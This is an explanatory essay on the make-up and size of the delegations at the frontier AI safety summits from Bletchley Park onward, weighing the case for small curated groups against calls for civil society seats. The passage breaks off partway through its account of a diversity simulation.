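# Who should sit at the table in frontier AI safety talks: developers, civil society, independent experts and the size of the group

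## What frontier safety talks are and who was invited to the first one

Frontier safety talks are meetings in which governments discuss the severe risks of the most capable AI systems, with or without guests from outside government. The first major one, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have since hosted summits in the same series, and Geneva is to follow in June 2027. Every host has had to decide whom to invite besides other governments, and how many. Britain chose to hold a small meeting and selected the guests itself.

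### The people at the table

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with those about to come out. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, while a narrow system does one job. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* similarly defines a frontier model as one that matches or beats the most advanced models of the day. In November 2023 that meant GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, and its rivals. The models that meet the definition, and the companies that make them, change from one summit to the next.

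The British hosts narrowed the subject to two dangers: misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack that a model makes easier, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other forums. This focus partly determined whom they invited, because Britain wanted people who had "already done thinking in this area".

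Governments need *developers*, the private companies that build frontier models, in the talks because these companies make the models and hold the information about them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said at the close of the summit that until then only the companies had tested new models for safety, and that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). Britain launched a public institute to do some of the testing, but such an institute still depends on the company to give it access.

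The same dependence is a reason to invite other people. A minister who hears about a model only from the firm that sells it can't check the account. An *independent expert* is a person or body that a host invites for knowledge of the subject and that no developer employs, though how independent these guests are is disputed. *Civil society* means organisations outside government and business that speak for a cause or a group, such as rights groups, trade unions, consumer bodies and public-interest research institutes. A union's claim to a seat rests mostly on whom it speaks for. A research institute may claim a seat both for its expertise and for the cause or group it speaks for, which is one reason the two categories are hard to separate when drawing up a guest list.

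### How Britain drew up the list

The host chose the guests at Bletchley, making them a *curated delegation*. A host can instead open registration to anyone, or let unions, companies or charities pick their own representatives.

The UK government began choosing participants in earnest about two months before the summit. In late August 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a roundtable with a range of civil society groups. The following week Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representatives for the summit, began discussions with countries and some of the organisations building frontier AI, as the government announced on 4 September.

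The government then limited the summit to around 100 participants, arguing that a small meeting would stay focused. Everyone else could contribute beforehand. The Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society held official workshops in October. Clifford took questions from the public on X, and Donelan did the same on LinkedIn. The government promised that the results of the workshops would feed directly into its planning. However, it published the first day's programme on 16 October, before the techUK event on the 17th and the Royal Society's on the 25th. Those two workshops were too late to affect the choice of sessions, though they could still inform what people said in them. All four partner bodies also received places at the summit.

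Executives at medium-sized listed technology companies complained that invitations went only to the firms with the largest models, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The complaint was slightly exaggerated, because Britain also invited security firms such as Darktrace and Trail of Bits, which build no frontier models. But the official papers describe no procedure for a company to apply and be judged against a published standard.

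On the opening morning, the UK government's press release *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* described the guests as a "small, but focused group" of AI companies, civil society and independent experts. Besides the countries and the developers, it names three organisations as guests: the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a London research institute that studies how data and AI affect society) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The government did not say which of them it regarded as civil society and which as independent experts, and the OECD is neither, since its members are governments.

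The group was also bigger than the 100 people planned. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a figure of approximately 150 representatives. Rappler reported around 100 politicians, academics and executives during the summit, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, later wrote in *France’s AI Action Summit* that Britain had capped attendance at 100. The figure of 150 is the better one to use because it is the host's own count after the summit. The day before the summit, the guest list already had more than 100 organisations and governments on it, each of which might send more than one person.

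### What the labels hide

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list has 120 entries. Academia and civil society formed the largest group on the list, with 46 entries, followed by 40 companies and related bodies, 27 governments besides the host, and 7 multilateral organisations such as the United Nations and the European Commission.

About twenty of the 46 are universities or academic institutes, with some overlap. The University of Oxford, for example, is listed along with two of its own departments, the Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute. Few of the 46 are groups that campaign on behalf of people affected by AI, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A critic writing for PoliticsHome complained that "civil society" at Bletchley had mostly meant British think-tanks and academics, with a few last-minute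 invitations to others. Think-tanks and academic institutions do make up more than half of the 46, but only roughly 13 of the 46 are British. The rest include institutions from Argentina, China, Singapore, Canada and, above all, the United States.

Several entries are in odd categories. Cohere for AI is listed under academia and civil society, although it was the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian developer listed among the companies. Academia and civil society also includes the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab in Abu Dhabi that builds its own language models; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funding agency; and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments set up by treaty. The company group includes Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; and the Omidyar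 Group, a philanthropic organisation. techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, also in that group, fit better because they are industry bodies.

These placings hardly make the list look more balanced than it was. If we move the seven entries that seem misplaced, academia and civil society come to 45 and the companies to 39. But the labels give little indication of what a guest was there to do. The government had named independent experts as one of its three kinds of guest, yet the list has no heading for them. A reader can't tell from it whether the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, came to supply knowledge or to speak for somebody.

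None of the 120 is a trade union or a consumer body. The TUC, the federation of British unions, co-signed an open letter protesting that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most.

### Two days and two very different rooms

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme divided the first day into eight roundtables with "multi-disciplinary attendees", so an invitation to the summit did not mean a place in every session. Four roundtables covered the risks of misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

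Outsiders chaired four of the eight roundtables that day, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The other four chairs came from governments: ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain, and Britain's chief scientific adviser. Nobody from a company chaired, and Donelan herself led the roundtable on what developers should do. Chairs had some influence over the summaries, because the government went over the published points with them. The summary from Schaake's roundtable describes the risks to society as "an existential threat to democracy", whereas the group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk. Neither summary attributes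 any point to a speaker, so readers can't tell who argued for what.

The second day was much narrower. According to the programme, Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Donelan met her foreign counterparts in parallel. Civil society, which the same programme mentions in its description of the whole summit, has dropped out of that phrase. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, which records the outcome of the leaders' session, lists ten countries and the European Union. Next to them it lists ten companies:

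- Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft
- Anthropic, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

The statement lists no civil society organisations, but the chair's summary mentions civil society representatives at the meeting of 2 November. One of them was Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies. In her published speech, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told the leaders and executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today" and asked for a "very different room" at future summits. Axios reported that three civil society representatives were "at the summit table", which probably refers to the leaders' session, since dozens of organisations took part on the first day.

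If so, the number of governments, counting the host, fell from 28 to ten plus the EU, and the number of companies fell from about 40 to ten. Academia and civil society went from 46 to three, though the second figure may be somewhat higher, since Axios may not have counted academics and the programme did promise "experts". British ministers chaired all three of the second-day roundtables covered in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries. Civil society guests issued their own statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for regulation of harms already under way.

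China's role on the second day remains unclear. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, took part openly on 1 November. On 2 November he was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants. The next day his ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to The Japan Times (2023) and Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that China's presence "might not be appropriate" in some sessions. Since two meetings ran side by side, Wu may have sat with Donelan's ministers and not with Sunak's leaders, but neither government confirmed this in the reports. The episode shows that a host can choose which governments take part, as well as which outsiders, and that the published attendance record may be incomplete.

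### Four summits, four ways of counting

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, with the leaders' session online. CSIS wrote in *The AI Seoul Summit* that it followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, but the published lists look different. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has 50 entries, of which nine are from academia and civil society and 18 are companies or related bodies. Inflection AI, which had been in the leaders' session six months earlier, is absent, and the Technology Innovation Institute is now listed among the companies. The list also has gaps. It shows 20 governments, while the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records 27 countries and the EU as signatories of the ministerial statement, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme refers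 to 30 countries at the ministers' session. None of these figures is a count of people. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives the summit's priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity.

France chose to hold a large summit. In a background text that IEU Monitoring (2025) reprinted, the presidency promised almost 100 countries and over a thousand guests from the private sector and civil society. CSIS later reported more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. They were all invited, so the comparison with Bletchley's 150 is fair up to a point, but the format differed. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a forum for all kinds of guests on the first day and a plenary for heads of state and government on the second, so the thousand participants did not all negotiate with one another. The five themes were public service AI, the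 future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

The New Delhi figure is of a different kind, because most of the people it counts came to a public exhibition with panel discussions. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* puts in-person attendance at about 600,000. Entry was free with registration. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, a senior official, S. Krishnan, said on the first day that there had been more than 250,000 registrations and that the ministry had not restricted them. The total is also uncertain. India's technology minister spoke of more than 500,000 visitors, according to Mint's *India’s AI showcase draws to a close* (2026). Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) reports over 500,000 "footfalls", which normally means entries through the gate, so someone who came on four days would be counted four times.

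The official delegations are more useful for a comparison with Bletchley. *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* quotes the Indian foreign ministry's count of 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial delegations and 100 countries. *Highlights from the AI Expo and Summit* (2026), published in the government magazine New India Samachar, adds 500 "global AI leaders" but doesn't say who qualified as one.

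| Summit and host | Dates | Stated theme | Attendance | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | About 150, per the UK government | Representatives whom the host invited, governments included |
| Seoul, South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 50 entries on the UK government list | Governments and organisations; no count of people |
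| Paris, France, with India as co-chair | 10–11 February 2025 | Five themes, from public service AI to global governance | More than 1,000, per CSIS | Participants in an invited forum and a leaders' plenary |
| New Delhi, India | 16–21 February 2026 | People, Planet, Progress | About 600,000, per Digital India | Visitors to a free public event, possibly counted once per entry |

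## The case for a small, chosen group

The organisers of the Bletchley summit deliberately kept it small. In October 2023 Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, said on X that the 100 or so places would be split roughly equally between cabinet ministers, chief executives of AI companies, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, he said the number was limited because Bletchley Park is a small venue and because the hosts wanted a tightly focused meeting, unlike the annual UN climate conference or Web Summit, a large technology event. The venue is the weaker reason, since the hosts could have picked a larger one.

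Many start-ups and investors wanted to attend, but Clifford kept the company places for firms "building the most powerful models", because the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk". Critics feared that the big companies would set the agenda. Clifford denied that he was letting them "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller rivals, Tech Monitor reported. Companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, he wrote, and companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. On this view, developers are invited mainly to be scrutinised, which requires somebody else in the room who knows enough to question them. Clifford's reason for inviting developers is therefore also a reason for inviting people who can challenge them.

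Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit on different grounds. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he conceded that some of the right people were missing, because the world needs a much bigger discussion than a hundred or so people can have. But Britain hadn't beaten other bidders to host the summit, and the alternative was "nothing at all", he said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. Having no summit would also have meant repeating the mistake of a generation ago, he said, when societies came to depend on technology that engineers had built without security in mind.

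This is a good argument for holding the summit, but it is weak evidence about the right size. The final count was about 150 people instead of 100, and the summit did not collapse. Martin himself wanted later meetings to broaden the conversation and keep the largest companies from capturing it. His argument supports a small group only if a bigger meeting would have collapsed or never started.

### Five reasons, and what each one assumes

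Clifford's main public argument is that a two-day meeting can get further into its subject if that subject is narrow. The argument holds only if guests who neither build nor study frontier models would pull the talk towards other matters, and if the host picked the right subject. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disputed that choice before the summit, saying that his institute was concerned about a remit that covered only frontier AI.

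A larger group leaves each person less time to speak. If everyone sits in one room and speaks equally, a 90-minute session gives 20 people 4.5 minutes each, 100 people 54 seconds, and 1,000 people about five seconds. Splitting the group into smaller rooms avoids this problem. Bletchley's hosts held eight roundtables on the first day, and 1,000 people in fifty rooms of twenty would also have 4.5 minutes each. But each person would miss most of the discussion, and somebody would have to combine fifty sets of notes.

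The argument from *candour* is that people may also admit doubts or offer concessions in private that they would never make in public. Robert Falkner, who studies international relations at the London School of Economics, argues that negotiators behind closed doors build trust more easily and are less tempted to posture. His example in *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (2015) is the early post-war trade talks, where privacy also kept protectionist interests at a distance. Whether privacy really changes what people say is an empirical question. The argument supports privacy directly, and small groups only because each extra guest may talk. Suppose each guest independently has a 1 in 100 chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is 18% with 20 guests and 63% with 100.

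*Protection of information* matters because some details are dangerous to spread, such as how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and because companies have commercial secrets. This is a strong reason for a short list at certain sessions, but it justifies less than it seems to. A company's secrets are worth most to its competitors, so a firm that won't speak freely in front of a charity has even more reason to keep quiet in front of a rival, yet Britain put ten companies together on the second day. For highly sensitive details, a private meeting between one company and one government makes more sense than a summit of any size. The UK government published summaries of the first day's roundtables on the same day, so either the guests said little that was secret or the summaries left it out.

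The remaining reason is speed, on the assumption that a short list saves time. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*, Clifford called it "remarkable" to have done so much in ten weeks, including bringing in China and getting 28 countries and the European Union to sign a joint declaration. A short list may save time in the talks themselves, but choosing people is slow, and an event with open registration avoids most of that work. Clifford spoke of "very tough decisions about invitations". UKTN's *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* complained that Britain had still not published an official list of attendees with little over a week to go. The Institute for Government, a London think-tank, likewise noted that the hosts lacked confirmation from key delegates until very late.

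### Counting the pairs

People often explain why large groups take longer to agree by counting the pairs of members who might have to settle something between them. Each of *n* people can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the total to avoid counting each pair twice gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 190 pairs for 20 people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. A group of 100 therefore has five times as many people as a group of 20 but about 26 times as many pairs.

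People in large groups negotiate in blocs, which reduces the number of disputes they have to settle. If every pair among 100 people had its own dispute, there would be 4,950. If the 100 form five blocs of 20, there are 190 pairs inside each bloc and ten pairs of blocs, or 960 in total. If the blocs settle their positions before they arrive, only the ten are left. The political scientist Miles Kahler, in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), cites research on such coalitions, including the Cairns Group of farm-exporting countries, in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that began in 1986. He also cites a scholar who thought that the great powers still dominated the bargaining, so blocs may simplify a negotiation without making it equal.

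The pair count is also misleading when a host uses it to keep outsiders away. Only 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley declaration, which makes 29 parties and 406 pairs, however many academics attended. A guest who signs nothing and can block nothing adds a speaker but no pair that must agree. Much of the summit wasn't bargaining anyway. *On the UK Summit* lists Clifford's objectives from September 2023, which included a shared understanding of the risks and a process for further collaboration. People can reach an understanding of the risks without striking a deal with everyone else present.

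### Small clubs in trade and climate policy

Most of the theory behind small meetings comes from work on trade and climate negotiations. It starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in the 1960s that larger groups fall further short of supplying a collective good, which benefits every member whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose an action costs 10 and brings a total benefit of 30, shared equally among the members. In a group of two, each gets 15, so either could pay for it alone and still gain 5. In a group of ten, each gets 3 and would lose 7 by paying alone, so they all wait for someone else to pay.

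Olson's example depends on members dividing a fixed benefit, but a hundred countries can enjoy protection from a dangerous AI model as fully as two can. Group size therefore matters less here than in his example, though every country would still prefer that another one provide the protection.

Kahler applied this literature to international institutions. He described the post-war system as fairly easy to join, with entry requirements for the trade agreement GATT and the International Monetary Fund low enough for weaker and poorer states to hope to take part. According to *New Multilateralism* (2021), he coined the word "minilateralism". By Falkner's account, he meant government through collaboration between the great powers, so the word originally referred to the members' power more than to their number.

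The journalist Moisés Naím gave "minilateralism" its popular meaning in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for Foreign Policy. He told governments to stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and to invite the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He put this "magic number" at about 20 for trade, 21 for nuclear proliferation and about 20 for climate change, since 20 countries produced about 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. He expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and replied that large talks had failed for over a decade and that others could join a deal later if they accepted its rules. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) makes the ethical case bluntly, arguing that an undemocratic deal on climate change is better than no deal. Like Martin's defence of Bletchley, this argument compares the small meeting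 only with failure, and never with a somewhat larger meeting that also works. Countries that join Naím's deals late also have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

David Victor, a political scientist who specialises in climate policy, proposed in *The New Politics of Climate Change* starting with about a dozen countries. Each would state what it was willing to do regardless of the others and what more it would do if they matched it. The EU had already made an offer of this kind, promising to cut emissions by 20%, or by 30% if other countries followed. A small group can more easily tell which offers are genuine and fit them together into a larger deal. Its members can also reserve some benefits for one another, such as better access to markets, which gives each a reason to keep its word.

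Conditional offers would suit frontier AI, where a developer might accept longer tests before a release if its rivals did the same. Victor also argues in *The Case for Climate Clubs* that small groups make it easier to work with the firms that develop new technology, and his later work describes clubs that include both leading governments and firms. But he sees small clubs as a way to get started, and writes that "eventually the clubs must expand".

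The theory fits frontier AI better than climate in one respect. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, agree that global public goods are easiest to provide when one dominant country or a small group takes the lead, but note that the two largest emitters, China and the United States, together accounted for only about a third of emissions. Frontier models come from a handful of companies, so a small meeting could include nearly all of them. Britain's second-day list of ten, however, had no Chinese company, which is a serious gap by Naím's rule.

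Falkner tested the theory against what clubs had achieved and found that small numbers help under certain conditions. GATT began with 23 countries and cut tariffs quickly because every member stood to gain from the others' cuts. Climate talks are mainly about sharing out costs, and a government that doesn't want to pay won't agree to just because fewer governments are negotiating. *Climate clubs* (2021) similarly concludes that clubs can make bargaining more efficient but struggle with conflicts over who bears the burden. A company that fears losing ground to a competitor if it delays a model will have the same fear in a group of twenty. A conditional deal can remove that fear, but only if the competitor is in the group.

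### An experiment with 5,180 people

Experimental evidence also suggests that small groups think well. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. They asked 5,180 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds for each. The audience then formed groups of five, with a sixth person to write down the answers, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

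The researchers compared group and individual answers for the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of the 5,180 first guesses from the TEDx audience. Guessing a second time doesn't explain the gain, because it reduced the error by less than 3% on questions that nobody discussed.

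Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a 2025 follow-up in which Navajas's team used online chatrooms to study how groups reached their answers. Groups did better if they broke a question into parts. For instance, they could estimate how many storeys a building as tall as the tower would have, and then the height of a storey. Telling groups to work this way improved their answers, though the effect was fairly small and there were only 30 groups in each condition. People who used the method alone didn't get the same benefit.

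In the experiment, small groups had an advantage only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups that had talked independently. One or two groups did no better than the same number of people guessing separately, so a host can't cite the result as proof that twenty people in a room are wiser than a thousand. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but pushed the groups' answers further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled more of the errors. The experiment therefore supports giving several small groups the same question. At Bletchley, however, each of the eight roundtables had a different subject.

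Bargaining also differs from estimating. The Eiffel Tower's height is a fact, and nobody in the Buenos Aires audience gained from a wrong answer. Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to general knowledge questions where people don't vote strategically. Suppose two delegates will average their proposals for how many days of outside testing a model needs. If one wants 10 days and the other wants 30, the average is 20, but the second delegate can get her 30 by asking for 50. Some questions at a safety summit are closer to estimating the tower's height, such as how much a model helps an untrained person carry out a cyber attack, but even there the company that built the model has a stake in the answer.

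### Who gets the seats

These arguments all concern the number of seats, not who fills them. A group of twenty executives would have the same speaking time per person and the same number of pairs as a group of two executives and eighteen trade unionists. Clifford's own plan for 100 people included places for academics and civil society alongside the companies.

Climate researchers ran into the same difficulty. Falkner found proposals for clubs of between two and twenty members, largely because their supporters disagreed about which countries were relevant. He compared countries by their share of emissions, of the world economy and of world population. China, the United States, the EU, Russia and India are in the top ten on all three measures. Japan, Canada and Brazil are in the top ten on two, and nine others, from Saudi Arabia to Bangladesh, on only one. Some proposals add the countries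 most at risk from climate change, and others add companies. Naím's example of a group for African poverty includes the countries most in need as well as the donors. Someone applying his rule to AI could invite the countries where a failure would do the most damage, as well as those that build the models.

Britain answered that it needed guests who had already worked on the subject. This is a strong argument, because two days leave no time for teaching, and a guest who knows how developers test their models can notice what a company leaves out of its account. It also answers much of the complaint from start-ups. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that the summit needed their perspective, but her examples were research budgets and state investment funds, which have little to do with misuse or loss of control. The argument works less well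 against Ryan Carrier, who runs the standards group ForHumanity and argued that governments and companies do not know enough about the harms by themselves. A person whom an AI system has harmed may know something useful without having published a paper on it.

Choosing people for their earlier work can also be circular. The host picks the subject, the subject determines who counts as an expert, and people who have spent years on a danger tend to think it important. The guests at Bletchley did hold differing views. The Ada Lovelace Institute got a place despite its public objection to the remit, and Martin describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between guests who feared human extinction, guests who saw mostly benefits, and people like himself in between. However, the optimists he names, Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, both worked for Meta, a developer. To get expertise without this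 bias towards its own view, a host could publish what it counts as relevant work before it sends out invitations. Without such a standard, a firm that isn't invited can't tell whether it lacked the expertise or the hosts hadn't thought of it.

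## The case for seats for civil society

A host that picks guests for their earlier work on severe risks will tend to leave out trade unions, consumer bodies and many rights groups. Civil society groups objected to this in the week of the Bletchley summit, in two documents with different signatories and demands. The documents are easy to confuse, partly because Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* called the second an open letter too.

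### An open letter and a communique

The open letter to Rishi Sunak came out on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The TUC coordinated it with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. In the text the TUC published, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited". They wanted a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm from AI, to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work after it. They didn't say how many seats this meant or who should fill them.

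Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States among the signatories, along with Amnesty International, Privacy International and Consumers International. It gives the number of signatories both as more than 100 civil society organisations and as more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, so the number of organisations alone is uncertain.

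People attending the summit signed the communique of 1 November. Scientific American counted 11 organisations, but the list that the Center for Democracy and Technology published has seven organisations and five individuals. One of the individuals, Marietje Schaake, chaired a roundtable that day. The AI Now Institute signed both documents.

The communique's signatories mainly wanted laws. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first and then to add independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, legal liability for harm, and powers for regulators to punish companies. They rejected voluntary measures. They also wanted a wider range of people in future talks, particularly from outside the rich countries of the Global North, and admitted that their views were those of "a limited few". The signatories were based in Britain and the United States, according to the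 Ada Lovelace Institute, which was one of them.

Groups outside the summit asked mainly for seats, but the guests evidently didn't think attending was enough, since they asked mainly for laws.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute as guest and critic

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out its objections nearly two months before it signed the communique as a guest. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) sorted the harms from AI into four types: accidents, misuse, supply-chain harms (such as poor working conditions) and structural harms (such as a few companies gaining too much power). They warned that a definition of safety based on extreme risks would in practice leave every existing system out of international talks. They also thought "frontier AI" was a poor target for regulation because there was no agreed test for it and the frontier keeps moving.

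Davies and Birtwistle welcomed investment in understanding the newest models. They wanted consumer groups, trade unions and organisations of marginalised people to take part in the summit and in any later international bodies, perhaps with a formal role in setting or scrutinising policy.

The institute has kept up its criticism at each summit since. After Seoul in 2024, its interim director, Fran Bennett, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what is dangerous and what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that set limits from the perspective of the people affected, as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. In Paris, the institute called the declaration "not strong enough", complained that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits, and found no means of holding companies accountable for harm, according to UKTN's *Paris AI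 summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

The institute first complained about too much attention to extreme risks and later about missing safety commitments, but the two complaints were consistent. Both times it wanted binding rules for companies, and it had always wanted a broader definition of safety rather than less of it.

By February 2026 it was organising sessions itself, including a panel in New Delhi on how governments could agree on and enforce *red lines*, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country should permit (see IT for Change's *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines*). The speakers included officials from the foreign ministries of Brazil and of Switzerland, which hosts the next summit. CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026) reports that the panellists broadly agreed that red lines must be measurable and that work should continue through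 the United Nations, though a single treaty remained distant.

### A say for the people affected

The open letter rests largely on the *all-affected principle* from democratic theory, the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The signatories quoted back to Sunak the British government's own statement that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". If that is right, nearly everyone should have a say in decisions about AI. They can't all come to Bletchley Park, so organisations that speak for them should come instead.

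In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the meeting decides, which depends on who takes part. Suppose a summit considers a minimum wage for the people who label training data. Labellers in Kenya would earn more if it adopted the wage. If it rejected the wage, nothing would change for them, and the host could claim that the decision never affected them, so they had no right to be heard. Goodin proposed counting everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. He accepted that this gives almost everyone in the world a claim to a say in almost everything.

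A principle that gives everybody a claim to a seat doesn't help a host choose whom to invite. This is a particular problem for severe risks, which threaten people everywhere. An engineered pandemic could kill a nurse in Lagos as easily as a British trade unionist, so neither has the better claim. If anything, the principle supports inviting more governments before more charities. Only 28 of the 193 UN member states took part at Bletchley, so the people of the other 165 had no minister there.

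The all-affected principle is much better for identifying particular groups when the harm falls unevenly. Davies and Birtwistle mention sexual deepfakes, which overwhelmingly harm women, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain, which mostly affect low-income workers in poorer countries. But Britain had chosen other risks as its subject, namely misuse and loss of control. The principle is therefore a stronger argument for a different agenda than for extra seats at a meeting about severe risks.

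### Who sets the agenda

Campaigners argue that who attends determines the agenda, because the people present decide which harms count as important. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argued that groups which get attention also get power. He thought organisations concerned with catastrophic risks already had connections to technology companies and an appealing story for journalists, so a government should have used the summit to offset their influence. He noted that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main philanthropic funds for European civil society work on AI spends roughly €2 million a year.

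That is a ratio of more than 50 to 1, but it overstates the gap. The larger figure covers technology companies' lobbying in general, while the smaller one covers one fund's spending on one subject. A fair comparison would set the companies' spending on AI lobbying alone against the budgets of all the groups that work on AI. The companies would very probably still be far ahead.

Schaake told Scientific American that powerful firms could *capture* the process, that is, steer public decisions towards their own interests. The magazine cited the official programme's term "frontier AI" as a sign of their influence, because it echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body. The shared word is weak evidence, because governments could have adopted it for convenience, and the companies that make the newest models are the ones that rules on frontier AI would bind.

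A seat at the summit also does little to change the agenda, because the host has already chosen the subject by then. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* therefore recommends that civil society groups, especially those from Africa, Asia and Latin America, help set the agenda as well as being represented. Even then, governments may decide the important questions elsewhere. Kak and Myers West, attending the Paris summit as delegates, complained in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private conversations outside the summit.

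### What developers don't know

Organisations that work with welfare claimants can see what happens to a person when a welfare office refuses them a payment on the advice of an AI system. A developer can't easily see this, even if it tests the model before release. Davies and Birtwistle argue that risk depends closely on where and how people use a system and doesn't simply rise with its technical ability. An older model can therefore cause unexpected harm in a new setting. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who signed the communique, told Scientific American that the main conversations at Bletchley left out the harm to workers who label training data. Marsh reports that some of these workers, in Kenya, earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic material for ChatGPT.

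Nicole Wheeler, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Birmingham, approved of the summit's narrow scope but still accepted part of this argument. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, she called it "unrealistic" to expect developers to anticipate every risk from their products, and she wanted people from different disciplines to look for risks that developers miss. Her argument supports inviting biologists as well as trade unionists, and biologists have more to offer on biological weapons.

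Lu Hong and Scott Page made a more general version of the argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value up to 100. A simulated problem solver looks for high values using three different step lengths between 1 and 12. For example, a solver at position 100 with the steps 1, 5 and 11 checks positions 101, 105 and 111, and moves if it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

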